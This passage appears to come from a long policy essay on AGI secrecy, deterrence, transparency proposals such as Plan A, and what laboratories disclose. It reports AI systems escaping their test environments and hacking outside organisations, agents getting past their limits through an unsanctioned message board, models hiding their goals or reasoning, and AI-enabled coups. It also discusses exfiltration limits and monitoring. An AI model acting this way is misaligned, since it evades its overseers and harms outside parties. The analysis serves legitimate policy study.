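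For that plan to work, China would have to see that the American lead was too large to overcome, so the United States would need to reveal a good deal about what its systems could do. It would also have to get through the period before its lead was decisive. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a competitor gives up when it is hopelessly behind but may gamble when it is only slightly behind.

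### Whether rivals could see enough

MAIM works only if each government can tell roughly how far the other has got. If Chinese intelligence misses an American bid for superintelligence, sabotage will come too late. If it mistakes an ordinary training run for such a bid, China may attack a project that threatened nobody. The American government also gains little from holding back unless China can see that it is doing so.

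Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written books about government secrecy and leaks, argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal suggests. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point also questions strategists' common assumption that great powers will know how fast their competitors are advancing and will recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

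*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House research centre, includes two discussions of why AI is hard to observe. Sarah Kreps points out that spies could count missiles, whereas AI progress depends on data, private code and computers that outsiders cannot inspect. Miles Brundage is more hopeful, because advanced chips come from a few companies and large data centres use a great deal of power. But he adds that a government that knew where every chip was would still face three problems: one country can run a data centre inside another, the same chips can serve many purposes, and better algorithms can get more out of them.

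*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts that states will act if a rival is building superintelligence, but it finds the proposed red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. It also questions whether sabotage could stop a project, since a state that expects to recover quickly from a cyberattack has little reason to fear one.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer MAIM's critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and that the right stabilising measures could reduce the danger. If they are right, poor observation is dangerous under any policy, so governments have reason to improve it. This is a fair defence of studying deterrence, but it does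 not answer Arnold's objection, because it does not show that governments can observe rivals well enough for deterrence to work.

Aschenbrenner's security measures would make the problem worse. Isolated buildings, vetted staff and disconnected networks would keep Chinese spies from stealing the weights, but also from learning that the Americans had paused for six months. In the 12-month example, China might attack while the Americans were working only on safety.

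A project could reduce this danger by disclosing its capabilities while keeping its methods and weights secret. For instance, inspectors might confirm that a data centre was not training a larger model, without seeing how the existing one worked. Brundage thinks independent auditors could develop such checks, but only after much more research and diplomacy. He also suggests the United States and China might each want the other's AI to be secure against theft, just as each wants the other to have secure control of its nuclear weapons.

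### Whether a faster race would be safer

Kreps argues that racing to AGI could make war less likely. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described how a state that arms for its own defence can frighten its neighbours into arming too. Each assumes the worst because it cannot tell what the other intends. The United States and the Soviet Union went through a series of crises under these conditions between 1945 and 1962.

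She expects the same uncertainty in the years before AGI, when governments know that something important is coming but not how close anyone is to it. The longer that period lasts, the more chances they have to miscalculate. Once AGI exists, it might help prevent crises by predicting how each side would react to actions such as sanctions or a blockade.

Kreps considers secret development one of the main dangers, so hers is not an argument for a closed project. She assumes that governments and companies can observe one another's test results and the scale of their training, even if they cannot see the methods. In 2025 she estimated that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. That now looks too long, because AI agents solved one of the Millennium Prize problems a year later. A shorter wait would help her argument, but only if governments and companies were as open as she assumes.

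Uncertainty would probably also continue after AGI arrived. A government that knew its rival had AGI would still have to guess how quickly the rival could turn it into superintelligence and what it meant to do with it. Most of the crises Kreps mentions came after 1945, when Soviet leaders already knew that the United States had the bomb.

Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks that speed itself is the danger because it leads competitors to cut corners. He offers some evidence that this had already begun by 2025:

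- Companies gave outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months.
- OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors did.
- RAND's experts thought that the companies were years away from defending themselves against sophisticated state attackers, although the companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years.

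Brundage admits that some of the faster testing may reflect better procedures, but argues that in that case companies would have fixed more of the known faults before release. His evidence concerns commercial competition, so it does not show how a single government project would behave. A national project might replace the pressure to launch products with fear of China.

James Fearon, another contributor, questions how much the winner would gain. Aschenbrenner believes that a lead of a couple of years could let a country destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch, by finding its submarines and sending swarms of tiny drones against its missiles. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions,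 and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them, so even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear power.

Karl Mueller, also in the collection, replies in effect that leaders may act on their fears even if Fearon is right about what is possible. He describes three ways to avert an attack on an AI project: protecting it so that an attack would fail, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the other side. Hiding a facility helps protect it but makes reassurance harder. Retaliation is difficult when the victim cannot prove who carried out a cyberattack.

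Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that those who favour racing underestimate its risks, including nuclear instability and the damage to safety research, and exaggerate what the winner could gain. They also think these supporters neglect the alternatives, mainly international cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of weapons, so neither could overtake the other by cheating. With superintelligence, he says, a country that secretly broke the agreement might win for good within months.

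Much of this disagreement depends on whether a few months' lead would be decisive. If it would, theft is a disaster, treaties are fragile, and a country that falls behind has a strong reason to attack. If Fearon is right, a country that came second would still be secure, and both sides could safely move more slowly and hide less. In the collection's final paper, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe share Aschenbrenner's doubts about conventional arms control, because governments can't easily tell military AI from civilian AI. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce visible differences between the two, such as separate hardware.

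### What China intends

The Americans who argue for a national project admit that they know little about Chinese intentions. Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* that he did not know what the Chinese Communist Party and its allies intended. He thought the party had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI, but advised the United States to plan for an all-out Chinese effort anyway. Kuiken told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report it. Arthur Compton made a similar assumption about Germany in 1942.

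Chinese officials have sent mixed signals. In November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, which Brundage sees as an early step towards common standards. Aschenbrenner notes that China's premier had heard concerns about the country's dependence on American open-source models. In 2026 the Chinese government publicly promoted open AI but privately worried about Mythos.

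Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who likened an Anthropic lead to a Nazi atomic bomb, seems to fear an American victory as much as Aschenbrenner fears a Chinese one. One researcher's post is no guide to government policy, but it suggests that people in Chinese laboratories would probably see an American Manhattan Project for AGI as a reason to work harder.

### Where the proposals stood in 2026

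*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) concludes that, as of 21 May 2026, Aschenbrenner had forecast technology better than politics. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions of dollars, and the democracies had not formed a coalition to build AGI. The US government had not used the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to start an AGI project. It had even loosened its export controls, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 had endorsed open-weight models. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines were still a year or more away.

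That summer the government gained more control over the laboratories but did not take them over. The export controls on Mythos and the framework for testing new models gave officials more say over who could use the most advanced AI. American companies were still competing with each other, so a laboratory that paused for six months would have let the others overtake it.

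## 2025 to 2026: The case against training AGI in secret

Aschenbrenner wanted to move AGI research to a guarded site so that China could not steal it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI, worries about how few people would be inside such a site. In April 2025 he published an essay arguing that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, which he had kept in his drafts for a year.

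### The argument

The AI Futures Project essay does not number its steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. **Forecast:** There is a good chance that someone will train AGI before 2030. For some months only a few teams, the project's leaders and its security staff will know what it can do.
2. **Forecast:** During those months a few dozen people will have the job of finding out whether the system is aligned. A similarly small group of executives and officials will decide which of their warnings to act on.
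3. **Forecast:** All these people will be in a hurry, and they will want to believe that they have not been taking huge risks.
4. **Claim about the technology:** Some alignment failures lead a system to stop people from noticing or fixing them. Once a system is more capable than people and has wide access to a company's computers, one such failure could be catastrophic.
5. **Forecast:** The likeliest result is a superhuman system that is misaligned, run by people who think it is aligned.
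6. **Conditional claim:** If the system does turn out to be aligned, the same tiny group will have unprecedented power over everyone else.

Kokotajlo concedes that a company could not hide AGI if training it required, say, millions of conversations with customers. A reader of the AI Futures Project essay doubted that there would be much to hide, because researchers already know which problems come next, such as memory and longer tasks, and outsiders could guess which of them a company nine months ahead had solved. Competitors may be able to guess this, but a legislator who guessed correctly would still have no model to test and no evidence to show anyone.

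Government involvement would not necessarily bring independent scrutiny. Kokotajlo expects the project's leaders to tell the president, even if their motives are bad, because otherwise an employee who exposed the project might persuade the White House to shut it down. If the president had already agreed to help keep the technology from China, that employee would look like a traitor. The White House would also hesitate to bring in outside experts, because any of them might leak.

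The insiders would have to settle questions that have no agreed answers. They might have to choose whose side the AI should take if the company and the government came into conflict. Or someone might propose a redesign that would let people monitor the system's thoughts but would cause a long delay and make the system weaker. Kokotajlo imagines the insiders telling themselves that the system probably isn't thinking anything terrible anyway.

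He compares AI developers with rocket engineers, whose new rockets still blow up despite well-tested laws of physics and detailed simulations. The engineers then find the mistake and try again. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a training process will produce, and they may not get a second try if a system hides its goals.

AI systems have already done some of what Kokotajlo fears. His interviewer at Lawfare recalled in August 2026 that systems at Anthropic and OpenAI had broken out of their test environments the month before and hacked outside organisations, which their developers had not intended. People noticed these failures, but Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI was releasing details of its incident only a few at a time.

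His estimate of the probability of a bad outcome deserves less weight. In a footnote he assigns rough probabilities to several kinds of misalignment, but they add up to 95%, and two of the categories are undefined. But the argument requires only a substantial chance that a few dozen people would miss something that a larger group would catch.

### Why he changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to think that openness was bad for humanity because it would feed an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI aggressively to seize power. He also thought that announcing milestones would make rivals speed up. He now believes that the race is to a significant extent happening anyway, and that rivals will be "racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He expects the Chinese government to find out what American laboratories are doing whether or not the American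 public knows. He says he is not confident of this, and is even less confident of his policy recommendations.

His evidence about spying comes partly from security staff at AI companies. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, he said they had told him their companies were "probably penetrated by the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] already". They thought China could take whatever it really wanted. This is second-hand, and security staff may be inclined to assume the worst, but it matches what Aschenbrenner heard.

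Kokotajlo also points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The comparison supports the claim that rivals learn secrets by spying. It is poor evidence that they race at full speed regardless, because Stalin waited almost four years to order an all-out effort.

The case against secrecy depends only partly on how rivals behave. If a few dozen insiders are likely to misjudge a dangerous system, that is a drawback of secrecy however fast rivals are moving. The claim that rivals are already moving as fast as they can matters because it implies that disclosure would do little to speed them up. If that claim is wrong, Kokotajlo has to show that the extra scrutiny is worth a faster race.

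### What he would publish

Kokotajlo used to picture openness as a single line, with published weights and code at one end and a sealed project at the other. He now proposes a compromise. The public would know what the latest systems can do, and scientists could study them, but terrorists could not get the weights. He wants chief executives to promise that they will not train AGI in secret, and he wants commitments or laws that would make it impossible to do so without breaking them. He gives three examples:

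- When a model reaches an agreed score on certain benchmarks, the company starts publishing its best internal results on every important capability.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers get access to every model that the company still uses internally. They can question the models and look for misalignment, under heavy monitoring, but they never hold the weights.
- The company publishes a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It keeps the document up to date, invites comments, and lets its own employees criticise it in public without asking permission.

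He thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the safety cases and studying the models. The lower part of that range is easy to believe. If 40 insiders work on alignment full time and 10,000 outsiders each spend a tenth of their time on it, the outsiders add 25 times as much labour as the insiders. If the outsiders worked on it full time, they would add 250 times as much. But an hour of an outsider's work may be worth less than an hour from someone who knows how the company trained the model.

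Kokotajlo admits that the same few people would still decide what to do, and hopes only that they would hear a wider range of arguments first.

He had already made a more modest proposal with the policy analyst Dean Ball. The two had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The next month, in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they agreed on four measures:

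- A laboratory tells the public when it first observes a major new capability, but not how it achieved it.
- It publishes the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow.
- It publishes its safety cases, with redactions where necessary. Regulators would not have to approve them.
- The law protects employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks.

California has since put some of these ideas into law. In Ball and Kokotajlo's version, a laboratory could report a capability through a government institute without giving its name. Anonymity would hide which laboratory was ahead, which is part of what alarms a competitor in Ding's model. But competitors would still learn that the capability is possible, and with so few laboratories at the frontier, they might soon work out which one had it. Ball and Kokotajlo would also let each laboratory define a major capability in its own safety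 plan, so a laboratory could avoid reporting by setting its thresholds high.

### How secrecy concentrates power

Kokotajlo once thought that the best way to stop bad people from seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first. He now expects the situation to be so chaotic that even good people would be tempted to seize power. He imagines leaders who have made reckless decisions and fear being put on trial if they give up control. They ask their AIs how to avoid a trial and get very good advice.

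Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how AI could help a leader or small group seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A leader who wants to seize power has usually needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that obeyed the leader could replace them. Someone could also build hidden loyalties into systems that other people rely on, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. Secrecy makes hidden loyalties harder to find and keeps others from knowing that they lack access to the most powerful systems.

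In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo gave the example of a chatbot with 100 million American users that quietly favours its owners' preferred candidate. He also asked how the Supreme Court could judge whether a president was using AI unconstitutionally if it did not know how the systems had been trained or what they were doing.

In an essay on principles for the AGI race, William Saunders writes that a project should meet an extremely high bar before its leaders hide it from their own legislature. He thinks that if there was serious doubt that Congress would approve the Manhattan Project, someone should have told Congress. Vannevar Bush instead hid the project because he expected resistance.

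One reader of the AI Futures Project essay replied that openness would not spread power. The reader argued that whoever chooses the goals of a superintelligent AI holds the power, and by default those people are the heads of the laboratory. If they tell the president, the power moves to the president. If they announce everything and try to let the public choose, the government may take over the process, or a flawed voting system may produce a bad result. The reader saw no existing way to reliably combine the wishes of billions of people.

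This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that publishing a safety case makes AI democratic, but Kokotajlo claims only that a small group is less likely to attempt a takeover if the rest of society knows what it has built. Courts, legislators and employees might not be able to resist a group that already controlled superintelligence, so the disclosure would have to come early.

### Whether it would help other American companies

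Kokotajlo's claim about spying applies best to China. As another reader of the AI Futures Project essay pointed out, American companies probably spy on one another less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos. Disclosure might therefore tell China little but still help an American competitor or a developer of open-weight models. It could show them which research direction to follow, help them raise money, and give them answers from a better model to train on.

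Another reader replied that the leader's domestic advantage matters only if the leader would use it for safety. An American company might keep going at the same speed even if its nearest American competitor fell further behind. The reader also thought that investors and people in the industry already mostly know what is happening, while outsiders without a credible source can dismiss it as hype.

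The first reader was not fully persuaded. A company that spends heavily on guarding its secrets may also spend heavily on safety. A rule that made every company disclose could then pass knowledge from careful companies to careless ones.

How much a competitor gains from a compulsory announcement depends on how long the secret would otherwise have lasted. Suppose Alder, the imaginary laboratory from earlier, reaches a milestone in January and would normally announce it in July, but a competitor would hear reliable rumours in March. A compulsory announcement in January gives that competitor two months' extra notice rather than six. OpenAI's response to the Millennium Prize rumours suggests that companies act on rumours. But a competitor that did not yet see why the work mattered, like Google before GPT-3, would gain more from the announcement.

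Competitors can also get a hint of a method from a score, as Soviet physicists did in 1943 from the bare news of natural-uranium reactors. If a laboratory today reported a sudden jump in how well its models learn on the job, competitors would know where to direct their own research. Ball and Kokotajlo's rule would not require the laboratory to explain the jump, but others could still draw conclusions from it.

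Giving 10,000 researchers access to a model is riskier than publishing a table of its scores, because a competitor would need only one cooperative researcher to collect the model's answers. Defenders of the proposal suggest automatic monitoring, and one sceptic accepted that if each researcher had a fairly small usage allowance, people could also check about one transcript in a thousand. These measures would probably stop large-scale copying, but they would do less to stop a researcher from noticing something clever about how the model works and mentioning it to a friend at another company.

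Kokotajlo answers that project leaders will exaggerate these downsides. He argues that an enemy state probably has the information already, and that a safety case does not help anyone build AI faster. He is convincing about safety cases and about China. His argument about American competitors also depends on the claim that a lead over them would not have improved safety much anyway.

### Whether the public would demand a pause or a race

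Public alarm could also feed a race, as it did after Sputnik. One sceptical reader of Kokotajlo's essay estimated a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would make safety spending worse.

The events of summer 2026 suggest the opposite. According to Kokotajlo, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other governments. OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. After OpenAI's July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, he lowered from 30% to 20% his estimate of the chance that the United States would simply race ahead.

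The content of the news may explain the difference. Americans learned from Sputnik that a rival was ahead, so the natural response was to catch up. The July incidents showed them that their own country's systems were out of control, and going faster would not fix that. If so, a company that published only its record scores would encourage a race, while one that also published its safety case and its accidents might help slow one. However, the 2026 petition is a single case, and its signers already worked in AI.

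### Whether outsiders would find anything

METR spent months in 2026 preparing a report on the risk that AI companies could lose control of their systems. A METR employee describes the work in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The evaluators had to explain in advance how each question related to misalignment, so they could not start with an open-ended request, such as asking a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff at the companies reviewed the answers before METR saw them. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

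For months, only a small group inside METR could see all the information and discuss it. In one exercise, a single METR employee tested a company's systems for three weeks and could not tell his manager how it was going. When the group could talk to more people, those people raised many considerations the group had not thought of.

Restrictions limited the outside review in this account, and the new ideas arrived when those restrictions ended. A critic could still cite the account to show that outside review achieves little, but it supports Kokotajlo's belief that more reviewers would find more problems. It also suggests that a heavily redacted safety case, which he and Ball were willing to allow in 2024, might leave reviewers in much the same position as METR.

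Some of Kokotajlo's allies doubt that new evidence would change anyone's mind. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of its 2026 plan argued that people who still dismiss the danger have already ignored plenty of evidence. The objection matters because Kokotajlo's reviewers would have no power to stop a project and could only persuade the people running it, or persuade a government to intervene.

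### From publishing results to publishing research

On 9 July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, released a much more ambitious proposal, *AI 2040*. It is a detailed story about the next fourteen years, which the group offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the recommended policy, called Plan A, as slowing research, forcing laboratories to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

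The plan starts with a deal that both governments can verify. Each would need to see how the other's AI chips are being used, and inspectors could check this without making anything public. The plan also calls for "total research transparency", which goes further than verification requires. Nearly everything an AI researcher can see, including code, experiments and designs for new models, would be open to everyone. Outsiders could pay to run their own experiments on the latest models. Model weights would stay secure, even from the researchers, and so would customers' data.

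In 2025 Kokotajlo wanted companies to reveal what their systems could do and to let outsiders question them. Plan A would also have companies reveal how they made those systems. He told Rodriguez and Cox in August 2026 that the plan's first principle was to buy time and its second was total research transparency, instead of projects hoarding their secrets to stay competitive.

The authors argue that if companies published their methods, regulators would no longer depend on experts employed by the companies they regulate. Smaller companies and other countries could catch up, which would make a monopoly less likely. Companies would also have less reason to look for dangerous shortcuts. One example is "neuralese", in which a model reasons in strings of numbers that people cannot read, instead of in English. A company might develop it today for fear that a competitor will. If everyone could see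 and copy the work immediately, developing it would bring no advantage, and each company could see that the others were not doing so.

They also considered more secretive versions of the deal and guessed roughly how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

| Arrangement | What leaves the research site | Algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, published at once | About 67% |
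| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved, and researchers going home | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, as researchers and inspectors stay on site | About 14% |
| No large-scale research | Nothing new to reveal | None |

The first figure is below 100% because some progress consists of better training data, part of which would stay private. The authors say they are not security experts, but if their guesses are even roughly right, a site that lets its researchers go home in the evening loses almost half of what it is trying to protect. Publishing everything adds only another 20 percentage points. To keep most methods secret, a project would have to stop people from leaving.

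### How each side would check the other

Only a few companies design and make advanced AI chips, and nearly all of them are in the United States, China or places where one of those two countries has strong influence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, explains how the two governments would use this to jointly control the supply of new chips. They would trace existing chips through customer records and the power consumption of large data centres, which the authors think would find 98.5% of them. The chips would then go to licensed data centres where each government could send inspectors. Some of the monitoring equipment does not exist yet, and Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to get ready.

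Data centres that only answer customers' questions would remain private. Limits on the connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training. Research centres would record all their activity and be monitored by inspectors from both countries and perhaps from others such as Singapore or Switzerland.

To keep model weights from leaving a research centre, the proposal would limit its outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. Alexander says the connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. That assumes enormous models or a stricter limit. A thief using the whole connection could copy a model the size of Kimi K3, stored at one byte per parameter, in about a month. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the content of outgoing data as well as its speed.

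The remaining 1.5% of chips could support a secret project. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is that research with a tenth of the computing power goes about a third as fast. By that rule, a project with 1.5% of the chips would go about a seventh as fast, so two years of work would take roughly fifteen. This fits the authors' estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. But the people running it could read all the published research, and any discovery that saved computing power would shorten that time. The plan deals with this mainly by slowing the search for new algorithms, so there are fewer discoveries to copy.

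If the deal collapsed, the two countries would have far more chips than when they signed it. Kokotajlo estimates that with 100 times the computing power, AI research would go about ten times faster. He therefore wants the new data centres to have kill switches that either government can use. As a cruder alternative, the United States could build its centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. If either side tried to seize a centre, its owner would destroy the chips first.

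Formal models of races show that the plan depends on the deal holding. Total transparency would give the United States and China the quick detection that firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to hold each other to a slow pace. But if the deal broke down, the two countries would be almost level and would know it, which is the most dangerous position in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### What it would give away

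The METR employee writing in Planned Obsolescence would like to see total research transparency, but acknowledges that it would wipe out most of the value of the leading companies' trade secrets and a large part of the United States' lead over China. Kokotajlo put that lead at about six months. Some of the lead comes from having more chips, which the plan would also restrict.

Publishing everything might also discourage some safety research. A company that tests its models for bad behaviour can now keep embarrassing results to itself or share them with a few auditors. If every result were public, it might prefer tests that its models were sure to pass. The plan acknowledges this risk. Outsiders with the same access could still run the tests that a company avoided.

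A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement thought the plan took the wrong position on secrecy. Researchers have published most of the ideas behind modern AI, including the transformer. The reader argued that if they keep doing so, someone may find an algorithm that produces superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make inspecting large data centres useless. The reader wanted controls like those on nuclear weapons research, with the United States and China each placing officials in the other's laboratories and no research published.

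Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases, though he was open to them if there was enough political support. Another participant pointed out that secrecy shared by two governments would not keep the deal stable, because once both had the efficient algorithm, either could run it without the other knowing. Whether to publish research depends mainly on how much future progress will require huge numbers of chips. If it requires them, publishing mostly helps people who cannot use the research dangerously, but if one good idea is enough, publishing that idea could be the plan's worst mistake.

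Kokotajlo's critics at MIRI would avoid the choice by stopping the research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research but keep today's safe applications available. Verification is central to their proposal too, because the two countries do not trust each other. But inspectors would look for forbidden work rather than read everyone's results, and there would be fewer new methods to leak.

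Governments can see the same evidence and still disagree about it. In the plan's story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job from small amounts of data. People around the world notice immediately and start arguing about whether to allow it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such a dispute short of destroying the data centres. Two governments are unlikely to sign an agreement that lacks such a procedure.

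Another critic, Séb Krier, complained that a small elite would decide which research to permit. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that regulators would ban only extremely dangerous research, and that everyone could see the evidence behind each ban. Seeing the evidence would help people expose a bad decision, but regulators would still decide what to ban.

The METR employee expects governments to settle for a weaker arrangement that gives outside auditors extensive access and the public much less. METR is already testing versions of this, and the employee wants more evaluators to work inside the companies. Kokotajlo has revised his view of the politics. He told Lawfare that the story should probably have put serious American regulation before the deal with China, since a country that already inspects its own laboratories could more easily propose mutual inspections. By then he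 gave Plan A an 18% chance of happening, up from 15% when his group published it.

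## 2025 to 2026: What laboratories hold back and what they must report

Plan A would open almost all AI research to outsiders. In 2026, outsiders still learned about the strongest systems mainly from what developers chose to announce. A few evaluators saw more, and laws in California and Europe required some reports, mostly about models on the market.

### How long capabilities stay inside a laboratory

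Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months referred to how long it takes the public to hear of a capability. The wait to use it can be longer, though for GPT-4 the two were nearly the same. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's system card, and the company announced and released it seven months later, in March 2023.

In 2026 laboratories sometimes announced what a model had done without releasing the model. On 5 October the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams posted a paper refuting two standard assumptions in their field. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Williams said that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

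The model must therefore have existed before 5 October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. If that was the model, customers waited at least five weeks for it. If it was a stronger model that Anthropic still has not released, they had been waiting two months by early December. OpenAI also solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September with a system stronger than anything it sold at the time.

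These cases suggest that the public now hears of some capabilities within weeks. Disclosure may be fastest in mathematics, because a laboratory wants credit for a famous proof. It has no such reason to announce that its model has become good at deceiving testers. None of these cases shows a delay of nine months, but outsiders would not know about a capability that a company had hidden for that long.

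A delayed release also hides more when progress is faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, holding a model back for three months puts it as far ahead of the public model as holding it back for six months did in the earlier period.

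Outsiders who see only a laboratory's public models can misjudge its progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but that the internal models make this argument untenable. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that companies run their AIs with something like 10,000 times more computing power than the public does. Wildeford's number is loose, but with more computing power a laboratory can get much more out of a model than a customer can get from the same one.

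### Risks that begin before release

Most safety testing has focused on a model's public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this approach suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer. A powerful AI can do harm before release if someone steals it, someone inside the company misuses it, or it pursues goals that nobody intended.

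Internal deployment means a developer's use of a model inside the organisation, before or without public release. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* found almost no rules governing it in 2025. The report's main concern is that a company might put a misaligned system to work on AI research. Such a system could influence how the company trains and tests its successor, and each new model would then do more of the work on the next. Customers would see none of this unless the company released a model.

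The incidents of July 2026 happened during the companies' own tests, so checking the models just before launch would have come too late to prevent them. According to a letter from the chair of a British parliamentary committee (House of Commons, 2026), OpenAI's agents got past their limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board.

Anthropic has since adopted a pre-release rule of waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. That is enough time for many automated tests, but less than the three weeks that one METR employee spent on a single company's systems.

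### What Anthropic said about AI-led research

Anthropic has disclosed more than most companies about how far AI is taking over its research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* covered a company paper that also called for a way to slow or pause frontier development worldwide. By September, Claude was writing over 90% of the code, according to the company's filing for a sale of shares. Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so outsiders have to trust both the company and the AI whose influence was being measured.

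METR has examined such claims three times, with growing access. In May it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with vague questions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 covers some unreleased models and refers to one only as "Model 2". The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But the private version, as quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although the company thought its central estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would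 have been more informative than "less than two".

For its own assessment, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their work and findings. The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

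On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the August report. METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. The public learned this on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. A warning that late is of little use to anyone outside the company, especially if progress has doubled in speed.

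### Evidence that METR could not publish

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that it was taking out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions freely and say where redactions had occurred and which findings depended on them.

Rivals learned from the headline figure that AI can roughly double a leading laboratory's rate of progress. This added little to what OpenAI knew, since it had already described how AI was speeding up its own work (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The redacted material could have been more useful. According to Mowshowitz, METR had seen measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, how much computing power went to each, and forecasts for a future model. A competitor could use those to decide how to allocate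 its chips. Anthropic's redactions therefore followed the line between capability disclosure and method disclosure fairly closely, and there is a good case for them.

The August wording is harder to excuse. Admitting that the speed-up might already exceed a factor of two would not have told rivals how to achieve it, but it would have changed how close readers thought Anthropic was to its own threshold.

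METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) raised a similar problem in a different part of the August report, on whether misaligned models might cause catastrophic harm. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Its best guess was that the risk had been low, as the company said, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do more harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

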